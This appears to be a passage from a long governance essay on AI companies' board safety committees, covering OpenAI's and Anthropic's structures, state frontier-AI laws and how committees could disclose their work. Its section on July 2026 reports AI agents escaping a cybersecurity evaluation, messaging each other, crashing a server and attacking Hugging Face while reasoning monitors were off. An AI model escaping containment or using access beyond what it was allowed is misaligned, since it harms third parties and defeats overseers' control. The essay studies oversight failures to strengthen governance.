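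At WorldCom, the telecoms company whose fraud helped bring about the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the audit committee did stop a problem. In the spring of 2002, the head of internal audit, Cynthia Cooper, and her team found that accountants had recorded billions of dollars in ordinary network costs as investments, which made the company look profitable. The chief financial officer, Scott Sullivan, asked her to postpone the audit, but her team took the matter to the chair of the audit committee. The committee questioned Sullivan and gave him a few days to justify the entries. He couldn't satisfy the committee, and the board dismissed him on 25 June, about two weeks after he had asked for the delay. The same day, WorldCom announced that it had misstated its accounts by about $3.8 billion.

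Every step from detection to consequences worked, and worked quickly because Cooper could reach the committee's chair without Sullivan's permission. But the false entries had begun more than a year earlier, and the company filed for bankruptcy in July. A special committee of WorldCom's board reported in 2003 that the audit committee had spent only about three to five hours a year on its work. This success is public only because it came too late to save the company. If the committee had stopped the scheme in its first month, the evidence might have been a few lines in confidential minutes that no investigator had reason to request.

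## The record of board safety committees at AI companies

When a safety committee stops a bad release, outsiders see little of it, and most public information about these committees comes from the companies themselves. The clearest evidence of a committee using its power is court testimony from May 2026 by Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. He said the committee had twice formally asked for a delay to a model. Two months after his testimony, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked another company. By early September, OpenAI had not said whether the committee knew about the warning signs.

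### OpenAI's two boards

OpenAI has a nonprofit board and a company board. The nonprofit controls the company, which builds and sells the models and became a public benefit corporation in October 2025. Directors of such a corporation must weigh a stated public purpose along with shareholders' profits. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the conversion in return for 20 concessions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by critics of the conversion, has checked which of them OpenAI is keeping.

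Several of the accord's terms concern OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. The committee belongs to the nonprofit's board, so its members owe their duty to OpenAI's mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity, not to investors. It oversees safety and security in developing and deploying models. It can require the company to reduce a risk, and can halt a release if necessary. Its chair may not be a director of the company but may observe the company's board meetings. The accord gives the company board's own committees no comparable power over releases.

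The company's board must also have an Audit and Risk committee of independent directors. According to Not For Private Gain, there was no public confirmation as of September 2026 that this committee existed or of who was on it.

With two committees, a defect could go unaddressed because each assumes that the other is dealing with it. Suppose OpenAI's internal auditors discovered that a monitor wasn't running during safety tests. They might report it to the Audit and Risk committee as a failed control or to the Safety and Security Committee as a danger. The accord doesn't settle who should handle it, because its phrase "the board of directors" could refer to either of OpenAI's boards.

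### The two delays

In November 2025, Kolter said his committee could request delays until the company had taken certain safety measures. According to Fortune (2025), he declined to say whether it had ever halted a release, because its proceedings were confidential. Six months later he had to answer under oath, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. He said that besides the two formal requests, the committee had "many other times" asked for information or data before its final review, and that this had also delayed models. He said the company had not pushed back.

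This is better evidence than a company announcement, since lying under oath is a crime. It also shows the directors asking for the missing evidence before approving a decision, which Enron's audit committee didn't do.

But the testimony leaves out most of what we would need to judge the committee. OpenAI released well over a dozen models between the committee's creation in 2024 and the trial, and two formal delays could be too few or about right, depending on how many of those models had serious problems. In the quoted answers, Kolter doesn't say which models the committee delayed, for how long, or what the company changed in the meantime. The lack of pushback could mean that management respects the committee, or that the committee asked only for delays that did little harm to the business.

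### Before and after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI's staff had several earlier chances to raise the alarm:

| Date in 2026 | What people knew or decided |
|---|---|
| May | An OpenAI team noticed that agents working on separate tasks were exchanging messages, but did not understand how much this mattered |
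| 27 June | Staff linked suspicious activity to the evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required" |
| 4 July | The agents crashed an internal server, which OpenAI then repaired |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations |
| 11–13 July | The agents attacked Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack, without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed that they were its own |
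| 18 August | OpenAI announced new safeguards and said it would revise its main safety policy |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarted its largest training run |

A safety committee could have questioned the decisions of 27 June and 7 July, but OpenAI has not said whether either decision reached the directors. It is also unclear whether anyone had told the directors about earlier escapes from test environments, although one employee admitted that "related incidents have been happening for a while". OpenAI has said the committee will oversee the investigation, so the committee's only publicly known role began after the attack.

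*Not For Private Gain* argues that the attack was foreseeable and avoidable, and that it raises doubts about how robust the committee's oversight is. The record supports the first claim much better than the second. If the directors heard in June that agents were misbehaving and accepted the advice to continue, they made a bad decision. If nobody told them, the failure was in reporting, and greater expertise on the board would not have helped.

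Part of the failure resembles the unmonitored browsing tool at the imaginary company. OpenAI has monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it acknowledged that they "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". An internal auditor could have found this gap by comparing a list of current evaluations with the monitors' logs. The auditor would not have needed deep knowledge of AI or any suspicion of an attack.

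The timing also shows a limit of the committee's best-known power. The models were still in testing, so a review just before release would have come too late. The committee's remit includes development, but the directors would have had to hear about trouble within days to act in time, because the attack came only two weeks after the advice not to stop the evaluation.

The investigation has also left questions open. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published an independent review in August, and METR listed as an open question whether the incident was part of a broader pattern. The office of Rep. Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, complained in a follow-up letter to OpenAI that the company had not said whether it had identified every unauthorised action or what had happened to the data and credentials its models took. The safety committee can require the company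 to act, so it doesn't have to rely on letters to get answers.

### OpenAI's safety policy lagged behind its models

A committee also needs a standard to judge the company's decisions against. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its main policy for deciding whether a model is safe enough to release, dates from April 2025. In it, OpenAI promised to add safeguards for models at the "critical" level of danger before any model reached that level. OpenAI then classified its Astra model as critical for cybersecurity without having published the update. The company took precautions, such as isolated test environments and extra monitoring, but Not For Private Gain objects that it improvised them under pressure. A director reviewing those precautions could ask whether they seemed sensible, but could not check them against a standard the company had set before it had a model to sell.

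OpenAI published a second policy in May 2026, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California's law on frontier AI and the EU's Code of Practice. It is narrower than the first. For example, the older policy commits OpenAI to working with outside evaluators, while the newer one says only that OpenAI "may" seek their input. OpenAI faces penalties under the California law if it breaks the newer framework, so the stronger promises in the older policy depend most on the directors.

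OpenAI announced the revision of its policy after the incident that the older policy should have helped to prevent. In its defense, OpenAI did not ignore the older policy. It paused some training and evaluation as Astra approached the critical level, and it slowed training further after the attack.

### Staff and overlapping directors at OpenAI

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee consists of part-time directors. The nonprofit has hired people to run its grant programmes, but there is no public evidence that it employs anyone to help the committee oversee the company. Under the agreements with the attorneys general, the company must provide the staff and resources the nonprofit reasonably needs, but the contract setting this out is not public. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking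 organization".

Taylor's answer is partly reasonable, since the people who test models have to work where the models are. But it doesn't explain who helps the directors check that work. If the committee's only experts are the company's employees, the committee depends on management for both the evidence and its interpretation.

The other main criticism is that the two boards have almost the same members. Every nonprofit director except Kolter also sits on the company's board. In late 2025, three of the committee's four members therefore sat on both boards and could outvote Kolter. One of them was Paul Nakasone, a retired general who once led US Cyber Command. OpenAI agreed that within a year of the conversion, by late October 2026, at least one more director would sit only on the nonprofit's board, but it had named nobody by early September. The two directors who joined in July, David Vélez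 and Robin Vince, sit on both boards, and each runs a company that is a prominent OpenAI customer.

There is a case for some overlap between the boards. A director who sits on both knows the company's plans and can vote to replace the chief executive, while an outsider might only be able to object. Altman is the only executive on either board, and he left the safety committee in 2024. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only the mission, so on paper both boards apply the same test.

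The overlap makes it hard to tell which role a director is playing. A director might approve a sales forecast that assumes a release in March, then have to decide a month later whether that release is safe. No rule can ensure that they disregard the forecast. A few more directors without company posts would help, and so would a lawyer and two or three technical staff who work only for the nonprofit.

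OpenAI is reportedly planning to list its shares in 2027 or sooner. The committee's right to approve or block the company's actions comes from a contract, which could make that right vulnerable if OpenAI restructured for the listing. The contract isn't public, so outsiders can't tell what counts as a "safety and security" matter or whether the right would survive.

### Anthropic's safety and risk committee

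Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Its SEC filings made it much clearer to the public who controls the company. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic has a board committee for safety and risk, whose members at the time of the October filing were Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

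Neither man is an AI specialist. Narasimhan's experience is still relevant, because drug companies must convince a sceptical regulator that a product is safe before they can sell it. Anthropic said when he was appointed that he had overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines. But he also runs a very large company, and with only two members the committee has no one to break a tie. Given the earlier evidence on expertise, the committee could use a member who has tested AI safeguards professionally, and it probably also needs its own staff.

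The audit committee is separate, and federal law protects it. Under Rule 10A-3's timetable for new listings, a majority of its members must be independent by about mid-February 2027, and all of them by November. The law does not require them to consider whether Claude, Anthropic's AI model, is safe.

### Who controls Anthropic's board

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, filed on 26 October 2026, describes an unusual division of power between a trust and the company's founders.

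The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special share that lets it elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. The trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic and to include experts in AI safety, national security and public policy. Existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company, as Anthropic explained when former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke became a trustee. The company intends to have five trustees, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

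The seven co-founders hold another special share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters and lets them elect the other three directors. Each founder who remains active has one vote on how to use the share. If the active founders cannot reach a majority, the share's votes generally follow those of ordinary shareholders, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026).

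The trust can't run the company or directly dismiss Dario Amodei, the chief executive. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust has to act through the directors it elects. If the safety committee warned that a model was dangerous and management went ahead, the trustees' strongest response would be to replace directors who had sided with management. That could take weeks, and the trustees would first have to learn about the warning.

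The trust has also gone without its board majority. In October 2026, the blogger loops noted in *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026) that one of the four board seats the trust fills had been vacant since Jay Kreps resigned in May. That left three directors elected by the trust and three others: chief executive Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela, who is Anthropic's president, and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected. Under the company charter in force before the listing, the chief executive broke ties, so Dario Amodei's side would have won any evenly split vote. The trust could have prevented this by filling the seat.

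Some observers doubt that the trust would have final authority even with all its seats filled. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule it. He also thinks it looks like a body designed for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. Bernanke's appointment fits that description, although a former central banker knows a good deal about supervising institutions that can cause a crisis.

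### Does an outside rule protect Anthropic's safety committee?

No stock exchange rule covers Anthropic's safety committee, so the board can normally choose its members, change its charter or dissolve it. The founders can't use their votes to remove Narasimhan or Liddell from the board, because the trust elects both directors. A majority of the board could still take either of them off the committee.

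Anthropic is a controlled company under Nasdaq's rules because the trust elects most of its board, as KSL reported. It has used the resulting exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and board chair, on its nominating committee. At many companies, this committee also recommends which directors serve on the other committees. If Anthropic works this way, its president has a say in who checks the company's safety.

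California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, gives some indirect protection. Large developers must publish a safety framework, including the internal governance meant to ensure they follow it, and can be fined for breaking it. If Anthropic's framework promised that independent directors would review every major release, skipping a review could break the law. But each developer writes its own framework and can revise it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change.

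Delaware's rules for public benefit corporations help even less, because only shareholders with large enough holdings can sue directors for failing to balance profit against the company's public purpose. A hospital that suffered an AI-assisted attack could not sue under them unless it owned enough shares.

OpenAI's committee has firmer outside protection because two attorneys general secured its existence, its main powers and a restriction on its chair. But Anthropic's filings show more about who holds power over its board.

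### Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI

The other four signatories aim to have a board committee meet by the end of January 2027, and they could give the work to an existing committee. For Google and xAI, this means a committee of the parent company, Alphabet or SpaceX.

Alphabet's audit and compliance committee has traditionally overseen the company's major risks as well as its accounts. In 2024, shareholders rejected a proposal from the investment firm Trillium to add responsibility for AI to the committee's charter. The following year, Alphabet agreed to create a separate board committee for risk and compliance as part of settling a shareholder lawsuit over its antitrust problems. AI safety would fit that committee's role, and its members could review audit reports on AI without also having to review the quarterly accounts. But a committee created in response to antitrust cases won't necessarily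 have anyone who can evaluate tests for dangerous AI capabilities.

Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold just over half of Alphabet's votes, so they can replace any director if they agree. Alphabet also has a financial interest in a competitor's safety record. Google's stake in Anthropic was worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Alphabet and Nvidia both bought more Anthropic shares at the time of the listing. Three of the six companies that are to agree on audit standards therefore share an interest in Anthropic passing its audits.

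Meta could assign AI safety to its audit and risk oversight committee or to the privacy committee that the FTC required. Rule 10A-3 requires the audit committee's members to be independent, but Mark Zuckerberg holds about 60% of the votes and can remove them. Members of the privacy committee have more protection, because Zuckerberg alone can't vote them out for good-faith work on that committee. But even if Meta added AI to the privacy committee's duties, he might be able to remove a member for opposing a model release for reasons unrelated to privacy.

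Nvidia has no controlling shareholder. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, owns less than 4% of the shares, and each share has one vote. In November 2026, Nvidia's board set up a committee on export controls, the government limits on which chips the company may sell abroad. Such a committee can examine whether restricted chips are reaching buyers in China. It does not cover whether Nvidia's own AI models are safe or whether the controls around them work, so it would not satisfy the accord unless the board widened the committee's remit. The audit committee is a closer match because it already oversees cybersecurity.

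SpaceX listed its shares in June 2026 and has until June 2027 to make its audit committee fully independent. Its directors oversee rockets and satellites as well as xAI's models, so a shared committee might have little time for AI. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* compares SpaceX with Anthropic and says the listing concentrated power in Elon Musk's hands.

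The table shows the most likely committee at each company. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had one specifically for safety before the accord.

| Company | Committee | Who can remove its members from the board | Outside protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit | The nonprofit's board | Agreements with two attorneys general |
| Anthropic | Safety and risk committee | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Nothing specific to the committee |
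| Google (Alphabet) | Risk and compliance committee | Page and Brin, if they agree | Nothing specific to AI safety |
| Meta | Audit and risk oversight committee, or privacy committee | Zuckerberg, with limits for privacy work | Independence rule for the first; FTC order for the second |
| Nvidia | Audit committee | Shareholders in general | Independence rule |
| xAI (SpaceX) | Audit committee | In effect, Musk | Independence rule, fully in force by June 2027 |

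### Where embedded evaluators send their findings

Outside evaluators embedded in a company could give its board safety committee information that management hasn't filtered. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in September 2026, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as confirming that it will embed evaluators even if the rest of the industry doesn't slow down, though Anthropic isn't willing to slow down alone.

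The accord leaves open whether evaluators' reports reach the board committee directly or through management. This matters because embedded evaluators will see problems long before anyone writes a formal report. If an evaluator had been reading the agents' messages at OpenAI in May, the useful response would have been to tell the engineers that day. The committee also needs to hear about the problem, even if the engineers fix it the same day, because otherwise nobody will ask why it happened.

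A sensible arrangement would have evaluators report urgent problems to engineers and the committee's chair at the same time, and regularly give the whole committee a list of everything they found, including problems the company has already fixed. At Anthropic, the trustees could receive a copy, since they can remove directors who ignore a warning but can't use that power well if they first learn of the warning from the press.

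The committee should also decide whether to renew or end the evaluators' contract. Unlike bank examiners, whom the bank can't dismiss, embedded evaluators depend on a contract for their access. If the head of the safety team controls that contract, evaluators have a reason to stay on good terms with the person whose work they are judging.

Evaluators could also publish their own conclusions, as METR and Redwood did after the Hugging Face attack. This would make it harder for a company to hide a finding. But executives might be more careful about what they let evaluators see, so the committee could learn less than it would from a confidential report.

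### Does founder control make the committees pointless?

At four of the six companies, the founders hold or dominate the shareholder vote. A sceptic could argue that a committee is merely advisory if a founder can replace its members, whatever its charter says.

A case at Tesla, another of Musk's companies, supports this. In 2024, a Delaware judge cancelled the enormous pay package that Tesla's directors had negotiated with him six years earlier. She found that several directors, including members of the committee in charge, were too close to Musk to bargain properly. He owned only about 22% of Tesla when the package was negotiated. A higher court restored the pay in December 2025 because it considered cancellation the wrong remedy, but the case still suggests that a founder can dominate a committee without having most of the votes.

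Defenders of founder control reply that investors can be a greater danger to safety than founders. OpenAI's directors used their legal power to dismiss Altman in 2023. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* recounts that he returned five days later, after pressure from Microsoft, venture capitalists and employees who held valuable equity. Most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. In this view, Anthropic's founders need their 50.1% so that nobody can force them to release a model early. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that Anthropic's models are safe. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quoted him as saying, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure."

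Votes don't protect founders from every kind of business pressure, even if the promise is sincere. Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, or about $68 billion a year at that rate. The $132 billion it had in cash and short-term investments before the listing would let it survive a long delay. Even so, a founder responsible for meeting those commitments isn't a neutral judge of whether a model needs three more months of testing.

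Anthropic can also reply that, unlike Meta and SpaceX, it has no single controlling founder. Amodei needs the support of three of the other six founders to use the founders' share, and the trust elects most of the board. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) also compares the structure with that of the New York Times, where a family trust elects most of the directors to protect the newspaper's independence. But Anthropic's founders have worked together for years and chose to start the company together, so they may rarely disagree. And if founders and employees can jointly overrule the trust, the check is weakest in a situation like OpenAI's in 2023, when employees with equity rallied behind the chief executive.

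A more modest defence is that removing a director is embarrassing. When a director of a US listed company resigns over a disagreement about how it is run, the company normally has to disclose the disagreement within four business days. Investors, journalists and regulators would want to know why a member of a safety committee had quit. OpenAI isn't listed, so this rule doesn't yet apply to it. The rule also does little if a founder waits for the annual meeting and doesn't renominate the director.

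The objection is strongest when a founder knows about a danger and wants to release the model anyway. No committee at Meta or SpaceX could reliably stop that, and it is doubtful whether Anthropic's could. But the staff who let OpenAI's evaluation continue in June didn't realise how serious the problem was, and as far as anyone outside the company knows, they weren't overruling a safety committee. A founder who wants to avoid that kind of mistake has good reason to want a committee that hears about problems early, and nothing to gain from replacing members who ask about them.

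## What disclosure would show that a committee works

Outsiders can't attend a committee's meetings, so they have to judge it by what the company publishes. Listed companies have published information about their audit committees for decades, but most of it would fit almost any company. An AI company that copied the format could publish several pages about its safety committee without showing whether the committee had ever got a problem fixed.

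### What audit committees publish now

US listed companies follow Regulation S-K, the SEC's rules for the parts of a filing outside the accounts. Item 407(d) requires a short report from the audit committee, usually in the document that shareholders receive before the annual meeting. The committee has to state whether it has:

- reviewed the audited accounts and discussed them with management;
- discussed with the auditor the matters that auditing standards require the auditor to raise;
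- received the auditor's written statement about its independence and discussed it with the auditor;
- recommended that the board include the accounts in the annual report.

The company discloses the committee members' names, how often the committee met, whether it has a charter and whether any member is a financial expert.

Because the rule fixes the four statements, the committee's report is almost entirely boilerplate. A committee that spent six hours on a doubtful sale and sent the accounts back twice would publish the same sentences as one that approved the accounts in ten minutes. Investors would learn something from the report only if a statement were missing.

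Many companies disclose more than the rules require, and the Center for Audit Quality counts these extra disclosures every year. In 2014, about 13% of S&P 500 companies explained what their committee had considered when it appointed or reappointed the auditor. By the early 2020s, nearly half did. But a count like this shows only whether a company mentions a subject. A sentence saying that the committee considered the firm's quality, independence and fees would probably qualify, even though it could apply to any audit firm in the country.

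Since 2019, auditors of the largest US companies have also had to describe "critical audit matters" in their published opinions. These are matters that the auditor raised, or should have raised, with the audit committee, that concern a material part of the accounts, and that required especially difficult judgment. The auditor explains why each matter was difficult and how the audit dealt with it, but doesn't tell investors what the committee thought. Most opinions describe only one or two matters, often about estimates such as the value of an acquired business, and the wording may barely change from year to year.

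The format would still suit AI. An auditor might write that its hardest judgment was whether a model had behaved well only because it detected that it was being tested, then describe the checks it made and how much doubt remained. Readers would learn more from that paragraph, written by the auditor rather than the company, than from a statement that the committee had met the auditor.

British committees publish more about their own work. Under the UK Corporate Governance Code, which listed companies must follow or explain why they don't, the committee describes the significant issues it considered in the accounts, how it addressed them, and how it judged the quality of the external audit. These reports run to several pages, though much of the text is also routine.

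A newer part of the Code comes closer to what a safety committee should publish. For financial years starting in 2026 or later, the board has to declare whether the company's material controls were effective at the end of the year. It must describe any that weren't, what it is doing about them, and what it has done about problems it reported earlier. The rule covers operational controls as well as financial ones, so a British AI company could have to include a safety monitor in its declaration. But the board decides which controls are material, and the first declarations won't appear until 2027, so nobody yet knows how candid boards will be.

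US bank regulators treat examination reports as their own property, and a bank that publishes one without permission can face penalties. Regulators keep the reports secret mainly because news of a bad rating could start a run that destroys a bank whose problems were fixable, and because bankers may speak more openly to examiners if they expect their words to stay confidential.

The argument about runs has little force for AI companies, because their customers can't bankrupt them in two days by withdrawing deposits. The argument about candour applies to them as much as to banks. But an AI company that kept its findings equally secret under the accord would be asking for a bank's confidentiality without accepting supervision by an examiner, as banks do.

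### What state AI laws require

Illinois, California and New York have each passed a law on frontier AI. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a shared template in which large developers publish a safety framework, issue transparency reports and tell the state about serious incidents. Of the three, only Illinois requires an independent audit.

The Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits begin a year later. Each large developer must then hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the law's section on safety frameworks (DLA Piper, 2026). The auditor reports whether the developer complied and makes recommendations. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026) and keep the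 full version for as long as it deploys the model and for five years afterwards (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

The public will therefore see part of the auditor's report. The law does not appear to require the auditor to send the report to the board, so a journalist could read the redacted copy before any director had discussed the full one. A safety committee can prevent this by requiring in the auditor's contract that the committee receive the full report first.

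How a company words its framework may determine whether the audit covers the committee. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) requires the framework to address internal governance. If the company promises that independent directors will review every major release, the auditor has to check whether they did, but has little to test if the framework mentions only "appropriate board oversight".

California's SB 53 does not require an audit. A large developer must review its framework every year and publish and justify any material change within 30 days, according to the statutory text on CounselStack. It must also publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model, including a summary of its risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. Readers may therefore learn that an outside evaluator took part without seeing what the evaluator concluded.

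One rule in SB 53 would strengthen voluntary disclosure by prohibiting materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. A company that published invented figures about its safety committee's findings could break the law, even though the law doesn't require it to publish any figures.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also relies on published frameworks and incident reports. Developers have 72 hours to report a serious incident. The law firm Akerman points out that neither New York nor California has a clear way to verify that a developer is following its framework. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI wrote to California's governor in favour of adding independent audits and shutdown controls to SB 53, according to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a review by critics of the company.

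The original version of SB 813, a 2025 California bill, would let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and certification would help a developer defend itself against some lawsuits. The certifying bodies would report every year on their overall results, the repairs they had demanded and whether developers had made them. Of the proposals discussed here, this comes closest to publishing a record of repairs. AB 1405, another California bill from that year, would require AI auditors to register with a state agency and give people a way to report auditors' misconduct.

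| Law or bill | Independent audit | Does the board see the result? | Does the public see the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly from 2028, on compliance with the framework rules | No apparent requirement | A summary and a redacted copy |
| California SB 53 | None | No audit to see | No; it sees frameworks and transparency reports |
| New York RAISE Act | None | No audit to see | No; it sees frameworks |
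| California SB 813 (2025 bill, original version) | Voluntary certification | Not addressed | Overall results, through reports to the state |
| California AB 1405 (2025 bill) | Registers auditors but requires no new audits | Not addressed | No; it would see who is registered |

### What critics want OpenAI to publish

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI separately requires the company to publish a report at least once a year showing progress towards its mission. OpenAI completed its restructuring in late October 2025, so the first report was due about a year later.

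Not For Private Gain listed eight topics that this report should cover. Several concern the Safety and Security Committee directly:

- What counts as a "safety and security" decision, with the wording of the contract that gives the committee its right of approval.
- When and how the committee has used its powers, including its part in the decisions before the Hugging Face attack and whether it reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon.
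- What money, staff and access to OpenAI's technology the committee gets, in specific numbers that readers can compare from year to year.
- How the company told the committee about safety incidents, and what the committee did in response.
- Whether the committee's rights would survive a stock market listing.

The coalition also wants to know how directors who sit on both boards handle their conflicting duties, how OpenAI decides whether a director is independent, and how it would carry out an old promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that was close to building human-level AI.

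These are reasonable questions, and OpenAI could answer most of them without revealing anything useful to an attacker. Knowing that the committee has two employees, for example, wouldn't help anyone break into a model. The list covers incidents and the use of powers, but not how many defects auditors have found or how many the company has repaired, so even full answers to all eight points wouldn't tell readers whether last year's findings were fixed.

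According to the coalition, OpenAI had not published a mission report by September 2026, and it is unclear whether it has published one since. Other sources have supplied a few answers. Zico Kolter testified in court that the committee had made two formal requests for a delay. On 9 September, OpenAI named the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano to the nonprofit's board, which met its obligation to appoint a second director who sits only on that board. *OpenAI Report Card* notes that nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors still sit on both boards.

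Even when the report comes out, it may be less informative than the coalition hopes. OpenAI is a public benefit corporation, and The Fletcher School's *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders* notes that the board of such a company largely decides what to report. A report on the mission could easily be mostly about the nonprofit's grants, which are real achievements and much easier to write about than a delayed release.

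### Structure and activity

A disclosure is useful if a ceremonial committee would have difficulty producing it. Information about a committee's structure is therefore the least useful, since a board can quickly adopt an excellent charter. Information about the committee's activity is somewhat better, and information about its results is best, although disclosing results also gives a company the most reason to cheat.

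The table lists what a company could publish about structure and activity, and how it might make a weak committee look strong.

| What to publish | How a company could game it | Detail that would make this harder |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | List powers that the committee can't enforce | The full charter, any contract behind it, and every change |
| Members | Call directors independent and leave out their business ties | The test of independence; each member's stakes in the company, its suppliers and its rivals |
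| Removal rules | Protect members' board seats but let management's allies move them off the committee | Who can do either; a reason for each departure, with the director's own comment |
| Meetings | Hold many short ones | Total hours, attendance, and time spent without executives |
| Private sessions with auditors | Allow five minutes when everyone wants to go home | Number and length, separately for internal and external auditors |
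| Staff | Count engineers on loan from the safety team | People who work only for the committee, and who sets their pay |
| Budget | Include the external auditor's fee in an impressive total | Spending on the committee's own staff and advisers; any request the company refused |

Outsiders need all three structural items even though they are easy to fake. Without the charter, for instance, they can't tell whether a committee that didn't stop a release had the power to stop it. Members' financial interests outside the AI company matter as well as their shares in it. *OpenAI Report Card* cites a $20 billion contract between OpenAI and Cerebras, a chip company in which Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and another OpenAI director, Adam D'Angelo, held equity. A director with such a stake might gain from faster growth at OpenAI without owning any OpenAI shares.

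Activity figures are better evidence that a committee is failing than that it works. Frequent meetings prove little, as Silicon Valley Bank showed, but if a safety committee met for a total of three hours in a year with six major releases, readers could conclude that it hadn't examined them properly. A company can avoid that conclusion by holding longer meetings, which would at least give directors time to ask questions.

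Disclosure should also cover the external auditor's terms of engagement. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships with the company, and they want standard contract terms so that companies can't shop around for a lenient firm. A safety committee could publish the total fees the company paid the auditor, the share that was for services other than the audit, and whether the committee or management proposed the firm.

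### Results

Results show what happened to the problems that reached the committee. But executives will want to improve these figures more than any others, and they can do so without fixing the problems.

| What to publish | How a company could game it | Detail that would make this harder |
|---|---|---|
| Findings by severity | Press auditors to lower the grade | Definitions fixed in advance; the number of findings downgraded after management saw the draft |
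| Age of open findings | Close an old finding and reopen it under a new name | Age counted from the day someone first recorded the defect |
| Verified repairs | Repair and retest only the example in the auditor's report | Who did the retest and what it covered; findings that management chose to live with, counted separately |
| Repeated findings | Treat the same failure in another product as a new problem | Findings grouped by cause |
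| Releases delayed | Announce an unrealistic date and then "delay" | The date of the committee's request, and what the company did before release |
| Management overruled | Stage a disagreement about something trivial | The decision at stake and what each side wanted |

Suppose engineers at the imaginary company connected the browsing tool to the monitor, but the next tool also launched unmonitored. They could close the first finding and record a new one for the second tool. If findings were grouped by cause, both would appear as one defect in the launch process that had gone unrepaired for several months.

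The number of times the committee overruled management is the hardest figure to interpret. Zero might mean that the directors agree to everything, or that executives withdraw bad proposals because they know the committee would refuse them. A high number could mean that the committee is brave or that management is reckless. It makes sense to publish the cases, but not to treat the total as a measure of how well the committee works.

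Someone other than management also has to check the figures. The external auditor could confirm them as part of its yearly work, and the chief executive could sign them, as chief executives already sign financial reports.

### Counting repairs: an example

Suppose an AI company's auditors made 40 findings in a year. Management reports that it has closed 30 of them, or 75%. The external auditor retests those 30 and confirms that 24 are repaired, so the verified repair rate is 24 out of 40, or 60%.

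A reader should also ask about the other six. If the auditor retested them and the defects were still there, management has been calling unfinished work finished. If the auditor hadn't reached them by the end of the year, the 60% figure may be too low. The company should therefore publish how many repairs passed a retest, how many failed one, and how many have not yet been retested.

The total can also hide the defects that matter most. The same 40 findings might divide like this:

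| Severity | Findings | Closed, according to management | Confirmed by the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Serious | 12 | 7 | 4 |
| Minor | 24 | 22 | 20 |
| Total | 40 | 30 | 24 |

The company has repaired 20 of its 24 minor defects (83%) but only four of its 16 critical and serious ones (25%). A company that published only its overall repair rate could raise it next year by asking its auditors to look for more minor defects. If they found 40 more and the company repaired them all, the overall rate would rise from 60% to 80% (64 out of 80), even if the company made no progress on the critical and serious defects.

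Readers should be cautious about comparing these rates between companies, because a company with demanding auditors will have more findings, and harder ones, than a company whose auditors spent three weeks reading policies. The disclosure therefore needs to include how deeply the auditors looked, and the AI Assurance Levels offer a ready-made scale for this. Comparing one company's rates over several years is safer, as long as the auditor and the definitions stay the same.

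### What one documented intervention would be evidence of

A company might also publish an account of a time its safety committee changed a decision. A useful account would give the model, the date, the evidence the directors found missing, and what the company changed before going ahead. Outsiders can use Bayes' rule to work out how much such an account should change their minds.

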